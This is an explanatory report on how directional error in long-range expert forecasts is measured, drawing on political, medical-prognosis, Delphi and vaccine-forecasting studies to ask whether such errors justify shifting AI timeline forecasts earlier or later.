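# Do experts' long-range forecasts err in a consistent direction, and does the error carry over to AI timelines?

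## What directional error is and how it is measured

A long-range forecast is a claim about what will happen ten or more years from now. Engineers make such forecasts about power plants, and demographers make them about populations. Governments and companies now care a good deal about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, often human-level ability across most kinds of work. Many of the forecast dates are still in the future, so people who rely on them look at how accurate experts have been in other fields. Some move the AI dates later because they conclude that experts expect new technology too soon. Others move them earlier because they conclude that experts underrate fast progress.

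Moving experts' forecasts earlier or later makes sense if experts tend to miss in one direction. Suppose a 2026 survey of researchers forecasts some AI capability for 2046, and similar experts in the past had to wait 1.5 times as long as they expected. A reader who trusts that record should multiply the remaining twenty years by 1.5 (the correction factor) and plan for 2056. If the earlier experts had waited only half as long as they expected, the factor would be 0.5 and the date 2036. The corrected date can therefore shift by twenty years depending on what the reader believes about past errors. Measuring those errors is harder than it sounds, because several common ways of scoring old forecasts can show a directional error where none exists or hide a real one.

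### Direction, scatter and calibration

A set of forecasts has a directional error when the average or median of its errors, over many cases, differs from zero. Errors that fall on both sides of zero and cancel out are scatter. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather-forecasting specialists, illustrates the difference with ten temperature forecasts. They were 0.8 °C too warm on average, while the average miss, ignoring its sign, was 2.8 °C. Directional error was only a small part of the problem, because lowering every forecast by 0.8 °C would still leave an average miss of about 2.6 °C.

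For dates, the quantity to average is the timing error, which is the date an event happened minus the date forecast for it. If a forecaster names 2000 and the event happens in 2012, the timing error is +12 years and the forecast was too early. If the event happens in 1995, the timing error is −5 years and the forecast was too late. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 has a horizon of ten years. A five-year error is larger relative to a horizon of five years than to one of fifty, so a correction factor multiplies the remaining time instead of adding a fixed number of years.

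Many forecasters give probabilities instead of dates. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 70%, about 70% occur. The usual measure of overall accuracy comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who says 90% and sees the event happen gets (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it fails to happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. Brier wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by writing down anything other than an honest estimate. (His own version ran from 0 to 2, because he counted the rain and no-rain probabilities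 separately. The modern version for yes-or-no events runs from 0 to 1.)

The Brier score doesn't show the direction of an error, because squaring removes the sign. A forecaster can also be poorly calibrated without erring in a consistent direction. Suppose half of her forecasts are 90% and those events happen 70% of the time, while the other half are 10% and those events happen 30% of the time. She is overconfident at both ends, but her average forecast is 50% and the events happen 50% of the time overall. Shifting all her forecasts up or down would make them worse.

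All these quantities are available for a set of real political forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that specialists and educated generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also estimated how likely various borders were to change. The specialists did well on nuclear weapons. Their 25-year forecasts gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that did not. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for a rule that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance.

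Still, at 25 years the whole group overestimated the probability of nuclear declarations by about 6 percentage points and underestimated the probability of border changes by about 3. Putting too much probability on an event by a given date is the probabilistic counterpart of naming a date too early, so the forecasts leaned early on nuclear declarations and late on border changes, though many of the same people answered both sets of questions. Lowering the border forecasts to correct for the nuclear error would have made them worse. The sizes of these errors warrant some caution. The forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and they put zero for 65% of all their judgments. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the paper describes the border shortfall as significant only at five years.

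The direction of a forecaster's error can also change with the horizon. If the risk of an event stays constant, a 20% chance within five years implies 36% within ten and 67% within twenty-five, by the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance in one period and *n* the number of periods. Most people in this sample who gave 10% or more for the first five years gave lower figures for longer periods than the formula implies. Such a person could be right about the next five years and still put too little probability on the next twenty-five, so a good short-range record does not show which way that person errs at long range.

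Forecasts that err in one direction in one period may not err in the same direction in the next. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports that professional forecasters do not repeat their systematic errors, and attributes this to unforeseeable structural changes. Its evidence comes from economic forecasts with far shorter horizons than AI timelines, but any correction factor based on past errors helps only if those errors persist.

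### Timing and wishes

People usually call directional errors optimistic or pessimistic, but these words confuse whether a predicted date is too early or too late with whether it errs towards what the forecaster wants. A doctor who expects a patient to live twelve months when the patient dies after six has named a date six months too late. A physicist who in 1980 expects commercial fusion power by 2000 has named a date at least 26 years too early, since no fusion plant sells electricity in 2026. Both erred towards the outcome they wanted. A useful term for this is wishful error, which can make a date too early or too late depending on whether the forecaster wants the event soon or wants to put it off.

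The distinction matters for AI because a finding that doctors and fusion physicists are both "too optimistic" does not show which way to move a date. It might support a claim that experts forecast what they hope for, but then the correction depends on what AI researchers hope for, and they disagree. Those who look forward to powerful AI would predict it too early, and those who dread it would predict it too late. A researcher with a large stake in the field could be pulled in both directions.

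Motives other than wishes might also bias a forecast. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to overstate the risks that make their own field important, because their careers depend on that importance. In 25-year forecasts, specialists in nuclear proliferation did overstate the risk by about 4 points, but non-specialists overstated it by 6. Measuring the error is therefore better than inferring it from a plausible motive.

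### Forecasts that have not resolved

When a forecast date passes and the event has not happened, the timing error is at least as large as the time since that date, but its exact size is unknown. Statisticians call such observations "censored"; this report uses "unresolved". Leaving them out is the easiest way to get the direction of error wrong. In an invented example, experts forecast that five technologies will each arrive in ten years. Four arrive, after 6, 9, 14 and 25 years, and the fifth has not arrived by year 30.

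| Technology | Arrives after | Timing error known at year 15 | Timing error known at year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 years | −4 | −4 |
| B | 9 years | −1 | −1 |
| C | 14 years | +4 | +4 |
| D | 25 years | at least +5 | +15 |
| E | not by year 30 | at least +5 | at least +20 |
| Average of resolved cases only | | −0.3 | +3.5 |
| Average of all five | | at least +1.8 | at least +6.8 |
| Median of all five | | +4 | +4 |

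A scorer who counts only the three arrivals at year 15 gets an average error of about −0.3 years and reports that the experts were unbiased. Including D and E at their minimum errors of +5 years each raises the average to at least +1.8 years. By year 30 the minimum average has risen to +6.8 years, although no expert has changed a forecast. It will keep rising as long as E has not arrived.

The median, by contrast, was +4 at both year 15 and year 30, because the two errors still unresolved at year 15 were already above the middle value and could only grow. The median is therefore usually the safer summary of a partly resolved set of forecasts, provided that more than half have resolved. However, it does not reflect how long the longest delays are, so a planner who would suffer badly from a fifteen-year delay cannot judge that risk from a median of +4.

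Forecasts whose dates have not yet passed produce the opposite distortion. Suppose experts predict that each of a set of technologies will arrive in 25 years, and someone checks after 15. Every technology that has arrived by then came early, so every forecast that can be scored was too late. Forecasts that were too early can't be identified until the 25 years are up. The same problem affects a tally of AI milestones that arrived ahead of schedule while other forecasts on the list are still open. An accurate assessment requires either waiting to score the whole list or comparing the number of arrivals so far with the number the forecasters expected by the time of the check.

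### How the choice of forecasts creates a direction

The forecasts people remember are not a representative sample of the forecasts people made. People retell confident predictions that failed absurdly and unlikely ones that came true, but they tend to forget a dull forecast that missed by three years. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that most arguments on the subject were purely anecdotal. Writers who thought long-range forecasting feasible listed a few prescient forecasts, and writers who thought it hopeless listed a few that had failed badly. Even if every example is accurate, such lists don't show how accurate forecasts are on average.

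Starting from events leaves out the forecasts with the largest positive timing errors. Suppose a historian takes a list of important inventions and compares their dates with the dates experts had predicted. The list includes only technologies that exist, so it omits those that experts promised and nobody ever delivered. The historian will therefore tend to find experts who failed to anticipate inventions. In the example above, a list of "technologies that now exist", drawn up in year 15, would contain only A, B and C.

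Vague wording is another source of error, because someone has to decide afterwards what the forecaster meant. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The event falls decades later if wide access means billions of users rather than thousands, so the same forecast can be scored as timely or as far too early. Another forecast from that year was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. A scorer who already believes that experts are overoptimistic can choose the strict reading each time without noticing. One remedy is to choose, when the forecast is made, the people who will later judge whether it came true.

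Even precise forecasts can be scored wrongly. Open Philanthropy commissioned a researcher named Mullins to study more than 400 long-range forecasts. Mullins delivered the study in 2018 and treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast said that in 1985 the deep-space tracking stations at three named sites would each have a certain set of antennas. They did, but they had had them since 1972, so the study recorded an error of 13 years. The forecast described 1985 correctly, but by the definition of timing error it counts as much too late, and such errors pull the average towards "too late". Other forecasts gave no date of arrival, such as one that the world's population in 2000 would be below seven billion. Muehlhauser notes that many of these received an error of zero, which pulls the average towards "no bias". He advised against drawing major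 conclusions from the study.

A forecast date is also ambiguous when it comes without a probability. An engineer who says "by 2000" may mean that 2000 is the most likely year, or that the technology will almost certainly exist by then. If the engineer means the second, most such technologies should arrive before 2000, and a run of negative timing errors would show good judgment. Few of the forecasters in the exercises Muehlhauser looked at stated their confidence, and those who did mostly used words such as "likely", which different people take to mean very different probabilities. So for much of the historical record, the direction of the error depends partly on a guess about what the date meant.

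### The revision test

Outcomes can take decades, but economists have worked out a way to check forecasts without waiting for them, using a group's repeated forecasts of the same event. If each forecast uses everything the group knows at the time, only new information can change it. Nobody can predict which way new information will move the forecast, so one revision should not help predict the next. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England paper on inflation, expresses the error in today's forecast as the sum of all later revisions, so if the revisions are predictable, the error is too. For example, if a group forecasts 2030, then 2034, then 2037, and the event happens in 2040, the error in its first forecast was +10 years (4 + 3 + 3).

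Forecasters often fail this test. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 adjustments that major forecasters made between 1978 and 1982 and found that they responded slowly to news, as though they disliked large, rapid changes of position. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as the ones before them.

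Repeated revisions in the same direction are strong evidence that forecasters absorb news slowly, but weak evidence of directional error. A forecaster who takes three steps to absorb each piece of news will revise upward three times after one surprise and downward three times after another, and the errors can still average zero. According to *Analyzing fixed-event forecast revisions* (2013), economists commonly interpret positive correlation between revisions as smoothing of this kind, and negative correlation as over-reaction. Revisions would show a directional error only if their average across many separate events differed from zero.

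A single run of revisions falls well short of that. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, four in a row will all go the same way one time in eight. Forecasters who read the same news and each other's numbers also revise together, so a hundred people who revise in the same direction may amount to one observation. In *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, Clements (1997) recommends pooling revisions across events when each event has only a few. For a question such as when AI will match human workers, there is only one event, or at best a handful of closely related ones.

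Looking only at technologies that have not yet arrived can make even a perfect forecaster seem biased. If a technology has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is ten years. After a year without it, the expected wait is still ten years, so the forecast date moves one year later. If the technology does arrive that year, the date moves nine years earlier. A 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −9 average to zero, so the forecasts are unbiased. But an observer who looks only at technologies that are still missing will see the date move later every year, and may conclude that experts always predict arrival too early. A receding date, as in the old joke that fusion is always thirty years away, is partly what we should expect for any technology that has not yet arrived.

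### How few long-range forecasts anyone has checked

Muehlhauser studied how accurate forecasts are at horizons of ten years or more and mainly concluded that we can learn very little from the record. He found no study that scored a large and reasonably varied collection of such forecasts without serious flaws of method. Some forecasts were vaguely worded or lacked probabilities, and even precise ones were sometimes hard to check because the facts were hard to find. For example, a 1967 forecast said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but the two sources available for checking it disagreed substantially, and one of them counted from age 15. He could rarely compare experts with a simple rule such as extending the existing trend, so he could not tell whether a high success rate reflected skill or easy questions. In many of the exercises, nobody had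 planned to check the answers, so the forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy.

The best-designed research mostly covers much shorter periods. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the nuclear and border forecasts, also ran the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament in which most questions resolved within one to six months. His earlier study of political experts included questions that looked up to 25 years ahead, but when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy added a note to the review about newly scored long-range results, which are the forecasts from 13 and 34 people described above. The researchers picked topics that change slowly enough to give a forecaster a chance. The same people also estimated the risk of nuclear war by 2047 and by 2097.

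Little work exists on how well long-range forecasting performs, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020). In that study, a small panel of specialists in AI forecasting rated research questions by importance. The question of how best to validate forecasts of AI progress scored highest, at 4.62 out of 5.

Muehlhauser's search deliberately excluded studies of a single narrow field, which contain more of the forecasts that have been checked. Doctors learn within months whether a prognosis was right, and energy agencies publish their projections alongside the prices that followed. To use such records for AI, we have to combine fields in which people forecast different things, over different horizons and with different hopes about the outcome, and then decide which of those fields AI resembles.

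## Doctors' predictions of how long patients will live

American hospices care for dying people without trying to cure them, and admit patients whom a doctor expects to live six months or less. Referring a patient is therefore a forecast, and it can usually be checked within weeks. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, tested such forecasts on patients admitted to five Chicago hospice programmes during 130 consecutive days in 1996. When a hospice reported an admission, the researchers phoned the referring doctor and asked how long the patient had to live. The doctors gave these estimates to the researchers rather than to the patients, so they had no obvious reason to soften them.

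The researchers obtained both a prediction and a date of death for 468 patients of 343 doctors. About two-thirds of the patients had cancer. Three years later, the researchers lacked a date of death for only about 4% of the patients, so they could check nearly all the forecasts.

The median patient lived 24 days. Christakis and Lamont counted a prediction as accurate if the patient lived between 67% and 133% of the predicted time, or 20 to 40 days for a 30-day prediction. By that standard, 20% of the predictions were accurate, 63% too long and 17% too short. A prediction that is too long has a negative timing error because it puts the death too late. Of the patients, 46% died at least a month before the predicted date and 13% at least a month after it. Under a much looser standard, which counted predictions from half to twice the actual survival as accurate, the accurate share rose only to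 34%.

The study probably missed some of the worst errors, because another 51 patients died before the researchers heard of their admission and 66 died before the researchers reached the doctor. Many of these people must have lived only hours or days in the hospice, so most predictions for them would have been too long.

More experienced doctors made more accurate predictions. Compared with other doctors, the most experienced quarter had 63% lower odds of giving a prediction that was too long rather than accurate, and 78% lower odds of giving one that was too short. Since both kinds of error were less likely, experience did not simply make doctors more pessimistic.

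### What the factor of 5.3 measures

People most readily quote this study's finding that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. Christakis and Lamont calculated that figure by dividing each patient's predicted survival by the actual survival and taking the mean of the ratios. It doesn't show that patients lived about a fifth as long as their doctors expected. A few patients who die almost at once can dominate such a mean, as an invented example with four patients shows.

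| Patient | Predicted days | Days lived | Predicted ÷ actual | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2 | 15 | 0.07 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mean | 30 | 28 | 4.5 | 0.93 |
| Median | 30 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.83 |

The mean ratio of predicted to actual survival is 4.5, mostly because of patient A. The median ratio is 1.25. The doctor predicted 120 days in total and the patients lived 112, so the ratio of totals is only 1.07. Inverting the ratio gives a different impression again, since these patients lived on average 93% of the time predicted.

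A mean ratio can also suggest a directional error when a doctor is equally wrong in both directions. If a doctor predicts 30 days for two patients, and one lives 15 days and the other 60, the first prediction is twice the actual survival and the second is half of it, but the mean ratio is 1.25.

The Chicago doctors did err toward overestimating survival, but by a factor of less than 5.3 for the typical patient. Predictions were more than twice the actual survival for 55% of patients, so the median ratio must be above 2. In *A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients*, Glare, Virik and colleagues (2003) report that the 326 cancer patients in the cohort had a median predicted survival of 77 days and a median actual survival of 24 days, a ratio of 3.2. The overestimate is therefore a factor of somewhat more than 2, about 3, or 5.3, depending on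 how the forecasts are summarized, and 5.3 would be a poor correction factor for an individual patient.

Correcting the doctors' average error would not have helped much, because their predictions were scattered too widely in both directions. Colin Murray Parkes, a psychiatrist who had published a similar study in 1972, remarked in a commentary on the Chicago results that the predictions would have been only marginally more accurate if each one had been divided by two.

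### Too long on average, but informative

Glare and colleagues combined the Chicago cancer patients with those of seven British and Italian studies. The eight studies included 1,563 predictions that could be compared with actual survival, all for people close to death from cancer. The median prediction was 42 days, and the median survival was 29 days. A quarter of the predictions were correct to within a week. Doctors overestimated survival by four weeks or more in 27% of cases and underestimated it by that much in 12%.

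Yet the doctors were fairly good at telling which patients would die first. The rank correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the doctors put every patient in the right order. For 981 patients, the reviewers also had measurements such as appetite loss, breathlessness, steroid use and general physical functioning. Together these measurements explained 35% of the variation in survival (on a logarithmic scale), while the doctors' predictions alone explained 51%. Adding the measurements to the predictions raised this only to 54%. So a doctor who predicts three weeks for one patient and three months for another has probably ranked them correctly, even if both predictions are too high. Predictions longer than six months, however, had no predictive value.

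Patients in the pooled data typically lived about 30% less time than predicted. Glare and colleagues considered multiplying every prediction by 0.7 to correct for this, but advised against it. The same factor would not have suited every study. In one British study, the median prediction was 56 days and the median survival was 14, so multiplying by 0.7 would have been far too small a correction. In another, whose patients lived much longer than those in the other studies, doctors predicted a median of 81 days and the patients lived 120, so the factor would have made the forecasts worse.

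A later and broader review, *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016), also found that clinicians tended to overestimate survival. It covered 42 studies of patients with any diagnosis whose illness doctors were no longer trying to cure. Where clinicians could name any length of time, the median prediction was too long in thirteen results and too short in five. Pooling the data as Glare and colleagues had done would give 44 days predicted and 25 lived, though White and colleagues warn that the studies differ too much for these figures to be relied on.

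Two of the review's entries appear to be wrong. It lists a 2005 study as underestimating survival by 86 days, its largest underestimate, but elsewhere describes the same doctors as overly optimistic. It also gives a median survival of 21 days for a group in which the middle half of patients lived between 43 and 180 days, which is impossible. Glare and colleagues give 120 days for that study. Correcting both entries would move one study to each side, so the count would still be thirteen to five. However, two of the thirteen studies use the same Chicago cohort and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

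Larger studies have since found errors in the same direction, though apparently smaller than in Chicago. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* summarises a Japanese study of 2,036 people with advanced cancer, in which 35% of predictions were accurate by the 33% standard and 45% were too long, leaving about 20% too short. The rank correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.69.

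*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* covers 1,833 patients recently referred to palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress in serious illness. When a doctor and a nurse agreed on whether a patient had days, weeks, or at least months to live, they were right 62% of the time. When doctors said that a patient would die within a week, they were right 77% of the time, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred within a week. These figures imply that doctors predicted only about half as many deaths within a week as occurred.

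### Where the direction changes

Doctors tend to overestimate how long hospice patients will live, whether or not the patients have cancer. Christakis and Lamont found that predictions were too long for 67% of cancer patients, 64% of AIDS patients and 51% of patients with other conditions, and too short for 13%, 22% and 27%, respectively. The tendency to overestimate was clearly weaker for patients with other conditions.

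Among cancer patients who still come to a clinic for treatment, doctors' tendency to overestimate survival disappears or even reverses. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists predicted survival for 200 outpatients, whose median survival was 7.6 months. The predictions were too short for 43.5% of the patients and too long for 23%. *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* describes an earlier study of outpatients in which Mackillop and Quirt asked oncologists whether each patient would be cured and, if not, how long the patient would live. The oncologists judged the chance of cure well, but they predicted the length of survival correctly for only a third of the incurable patients. Their errors were split almost equally between too long and too short.

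Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, got even better results by asking a different question. For each of 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer, oncologists estimated how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. Median survival was 12 months, and the estimates were well calibrated. For example, 10% of the patients died before the time that oncologists expected 90% to reach. The wording may have helped because it made the oncologists think about a group of similar patients, as the outside view recommends, and didn't force them to choose one number.

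Outside hospice and cancer care, researchers tend not to ask doctors how long a patient will live. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, for instance, reviews studies in which surgeons estimated a patient's risk of dying, usually within about 30 days of an operation. Other researchers ask doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within the next year. In *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024) combined 56 groups of patients, 68,829 people in all, and found that doctors had identified 69% of those who died. Yes-or-no answers don't show how far off a doctor's timing was, and the missed deaths have to be weighed against the patients who lived although doctors expected them to die. Doctors overestimate how long patients in their last weeks or few months will live, but these studies don't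 establish that they do so in general.

### Attachment, bad news and late referral

An obvious explanation is that doctors grow fond of their patients. Julia Smith, a hospice medical director, proposed it in another commentary on the Chicago study. She recalled a woman with breast cancer whose bleeding she had thought was reversible. Smith had not discussed resuscitation because she did not want to frighten the woman, who went into shock that night. If attachment causes the error, doctors who have known a patient longer should give longer predictions.

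Christakis and Lamont found that doctors who had known a patient longer made more errors, and they suggest that a less involved colleague might do better. But the example they report doesn't support the theory that attachment makes doctors overestimate survival. Each extra year of acquaintance raised the odds of a prediction that was too *short*, rather than accurate, by 12%. A recent examination was also associated with predictions that were too short. Three-quarters of the doctors called themselves optimists, but accuracy did not differ notably with how they rated themselves. In a study with 987 estimates that White and colleagues include, the length of acquaintance made no difference to accuracy. Familiarity may make doctors' predictions less accurate, but there is little sign here that it causes the overestimates.

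Reluctance to give bad news is a better-supported explanation, mainly for what doctors tell patients. *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (Lamont and Christakis, 2001) compared doctors' best estimates with what they would tell patients, using the cancer patients from the Chicago cohort. The researchers first asked each doctor for a best estimate, and twenty questions later asked what the doctor would say if the patient or family insisted on a figure. The doctor would have given the same estimate for 37% of the patients, no estimate for 23%, and a different one for the remaining 40%. In seven out of ten of those last cases, the figure was longer than the best estimate.

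Doctors gave the researchers a median survival estimate of 75 days and would have told patients a median of 90, but the patients lived a median of 26. Most of the error was therefore in the doctors' own estimates, which were about 49 days too long, and softening them for patients would have added about 15 more. The 75-day and 90-day medians cover slightly different groups, since some patients would have received no figure, and the conversations were hypothetical. Doctors were also more inclined to lengthen an estimate when they expected the patient to die soon. Their own estimates averaged 81 days for patients who would have been given a longer figure, compared with 117 days for those who would have been told the doctor's actual estimate.

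Doctors add this time partly because they think hope does some good. *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* recounts interviews with 51 oncologists. Most believed that hopeful patients live better and cope better with treatment, but not that they live longer, and 88% said they tried to make patients' attitudes more optimistic.

A doctor may think it worse to predict a death too soon than too late, and so may also give a researcher a figure towards the long end of what seems plausible. Alexander and Christakis (2008) looked for this by comparing the probabilities that doctors assigned to different survival times with the single estimates they gave. The probabilities were already biased towards longer survival. The bias was larger in the single estimates, and larger still in the estimates doctors gave to patients. So part of the error in a survival forecast comes from choosing a single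 figure, and part from a mistaken belief about how long the patient will live.

A third explanation is that these studies include many patients who are already close to death. Doctors often refer people to a hospice in a crisis, and about 7% of those referred in Chicago died within hours. *Appropriate Timing of End-of-Life Care* reports on Dutch patients who qualified for a package of terminal care between 2009 and 2014 because a doctor expected them to live less than 90 days. In national records, their median survival was 15 days. Most of the doctors' forecasts were correct, since nearly 88% of the patients died within the required three months. But people in their last two or three weeks make up a large part of such a group, and a doctor who predicts the usual survival for their disease will overestimate how long most of them will live.

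This would explain why oncologists tend to overestimate survival in hospices but not in their clinics, although the comparison is between different doctors, countries and decades. Christakis and Lamont also found that errors were smaller for patients who lived longer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because among patients given the same prediction, those who die first will always have had their survival overestimated the most, however good the doctor is.

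Late referral doesn't excuse the forecasts either. The Chicago doctors knew that their patients were entering a hospice and could have allowed for how soon such patients usually die. The six-month rule should even have pushed the measured error toward pessimism. If a doctor wrongly gives a dying patient two years, that patient doesn't qualify for a hospice, so the mistake never appears in a study of hospice admissions.

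### Short horizons and frequent feedback

Doctors predict survival over days to months and soon find out whether they were right. In the year before the study, the typical Chicago doctor had referred eight patients to a hospice and cared for five with the same diagnosis as the patient in question. Death is certain, its date is recorded, and each case can be compared with thousands of earlier ones. Directional error is therefore better measured in survival prediction than in any other field commonly compared with AI timelines. These same conditions make it the least similar of those fields to technology forecasting, where experts predict unprecedented events decades ahead and may retire before they learn the outcome.

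Frequent feedback has not removed the error. Parkes found in 1972 that doctors' predictions for cancer patients were often wrong and usually too long, and he later concluded from the Chicago results that doctors had not improved in 27 years. Radiation oncologists at a Toronto clinic repeated a study of their own predictions after about ten years. Razvi, Chan and colleagues report in *Are we better a decade later in the accuracy of survival prediction* that accuracy had fallen. In Chicago, doctors who had referred more patients to hospices in the past year were no more accurate than the others, and experience made a difference only over a whole career.

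## Forecasts of medical advances

Doctors usually find out within months whether they correctly predicted how long a patient would live, but experts who predict new treatments may have to wait decades, and hardly anyone goes back to check. For *Past speculations of the future* (2016), Doos, Packer and colleagues searched for studies that had forecast health technologies 3 to 20 years ahead. They found 15, from countries including Britain, Japan, South Africa and China, and in 13 of them the forecasters had consulted experts. Their first searches for research on whether such forecasts come true found only two evaluations.

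Two studies checked forecasts of medical advances, but neither settles the direction of error. In one, oncologists judged which new cancer drugs would have an impact in Denmark over the next five years. They were good at recognising the drugs that would not, but missed 37% of those that did. This suggests they underrated new drugs, but the misses would have to be weighed against any drugs they wrongly expected to have an impact. In the other, researchers reviewed 20 predictions about the adoption and effects of four technologies, including robot-assisted surgery, and judged five inaccurate. They attributed the errors partly to unusual licensing and payment decisions, which can speed up a technology or hold it back.

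### Delphi panels checked after thirty years

Several of the 15 forecasts used the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the early Cold War. An organiser sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer separately and anonymously. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the experts' reasons, and each expert can revise their own. The answers usually converge over two or more rounds, and the organiser reports the median as the group's forecast. Anonymity stops a senior or talkative member from swaying the others.

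The feedback brings the panel's forecasts closer together, but it can't remove a shared error. If most members expect a treatment ten years too soon, the few who named a later date will see that they disagree with the group, and some will move towards the group's wrong date.

Delphi forecasts are almost never checked after thirty years, but Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked one made in 1981 about mental health care. According to Kott and Perconti's summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), the forecasters predicted that nine of 18 scenarios would occur and the other nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had turned out right.

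The direction of error depends on how many of the five wrong forecasts were too early and how many were too late. A forecast was too early if the event it predicted had not happened by 2011, and too late if it said an event would not happen by then and the event did. Kott and Perconti give only the total, but even the full breakdown would be little evidence of a consistent direction. If the forecasters had no directional error, each mistake was about equally likely to be too early or too late, and all five would err in the same direction one time in 16. A split of four to one or more lopsided would happen more than a third of the time. Even the success rate is uncertain, since 13 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 90%.

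*A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) checked forecasts from 1987, when 50 licensed professionals judged 31 scenarios for the future of this therapy, which helps people regain memory, attention and reasoning after a brain injury. About 80% of the panel's judgments on whether an event would occur were right. Its mistakes were significantly more often expecting events that did not happen than missing events that did, so the panel was too early more often than too late, though there can only have been about six mistakes.

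Finley and Parente also asked 12 practitioners when the other scenarios had happened, and found the panel's dates accurate to within one to five years. That range leaves out the expected events that never happened, so it overstates the panel's accuracy on timing. The practitioners were also recalling events from up to thirty years earlier. According to the paper, the panel's dates had a general bias towards "underestimating the occurrence of the events". That could mean the panel underestimated how long events would take, which would agree with the other result, or that events happened sooner than the panel expected.

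### Promises from the laboratory

Scientists who report a discovery often add that it could lead to a treatment. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed up 101 articles, published in six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, whose authors had clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in a published randomised trial. Nineteen had at least one favourable trial, five were licensed for clinical use, and one was widely used.

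Because this study starts from the promises, it includes the 70 or so ideas that never reached a randomised trial, but it is still hard to say how wrong the scientists were. If they meant that patients would have the treatment within twenty years, 96 of the 101 promises were too early. If they meant only that it might happen eventually, there is no date to check the promises against, and some could still come true. Scientists also have to interest editors and funders, so their written claims may have been more hopeful than the probabilities they would have given if asked.

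The best-known failed forecast in medicine has a similar ambiguity. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial in volunteers began in 1987, so her forecast was about a year too early. People often retell it as a promise of a vaccine within two years. On that reading the error was at least 35 years by 2021, when *Barriers Influencing Vaccine Development Timelines* still listed HIV among the infections that no vaccine could prevent.

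The retold version is still a useful warning that people can predict little about the end of testing from its start. Researchers in 1984 knew little about what would make an HIV vaccine difficult. The virus mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells, and almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so vaccine researchers had no successful immune response to copy.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Experts made the opposite error in 2020. For *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) wrote to 72 vaccine specialists that June, and 28 answered. The respondents had a median of 25 years' experience, and most worked in Canada and in universities. Each gave a best-guess, earliest and latest date for three milestones. The table compares the median dates, as listed in the university news article *Expert opinion* (McGill Reporter), with what happened.

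| Milestone in the US or Canada | Soonest | Best estimate | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | By December 2020 |
| Vaccine for people at highest risk | February 2021 | March/April 2021 | December 2021 | Mid-December 2020, starting with health workers |
| Vaccine for the general public | June 2021 | September/October 2021 | July 2022 | Late spring 2021 |

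All three milestones arrived on or before the earliest date the typical expert thought possible. Counting from the start of July 2020, the experts expected a vaccine to be available to the general public in about 15 months, and it took 10 or 11. They expected the other two milestones in about nine months, and these took between five and six. Multiplying the experts' expected waiting times by 0.6 or 0.7 would have brought all three forecasts close to the actual dates.

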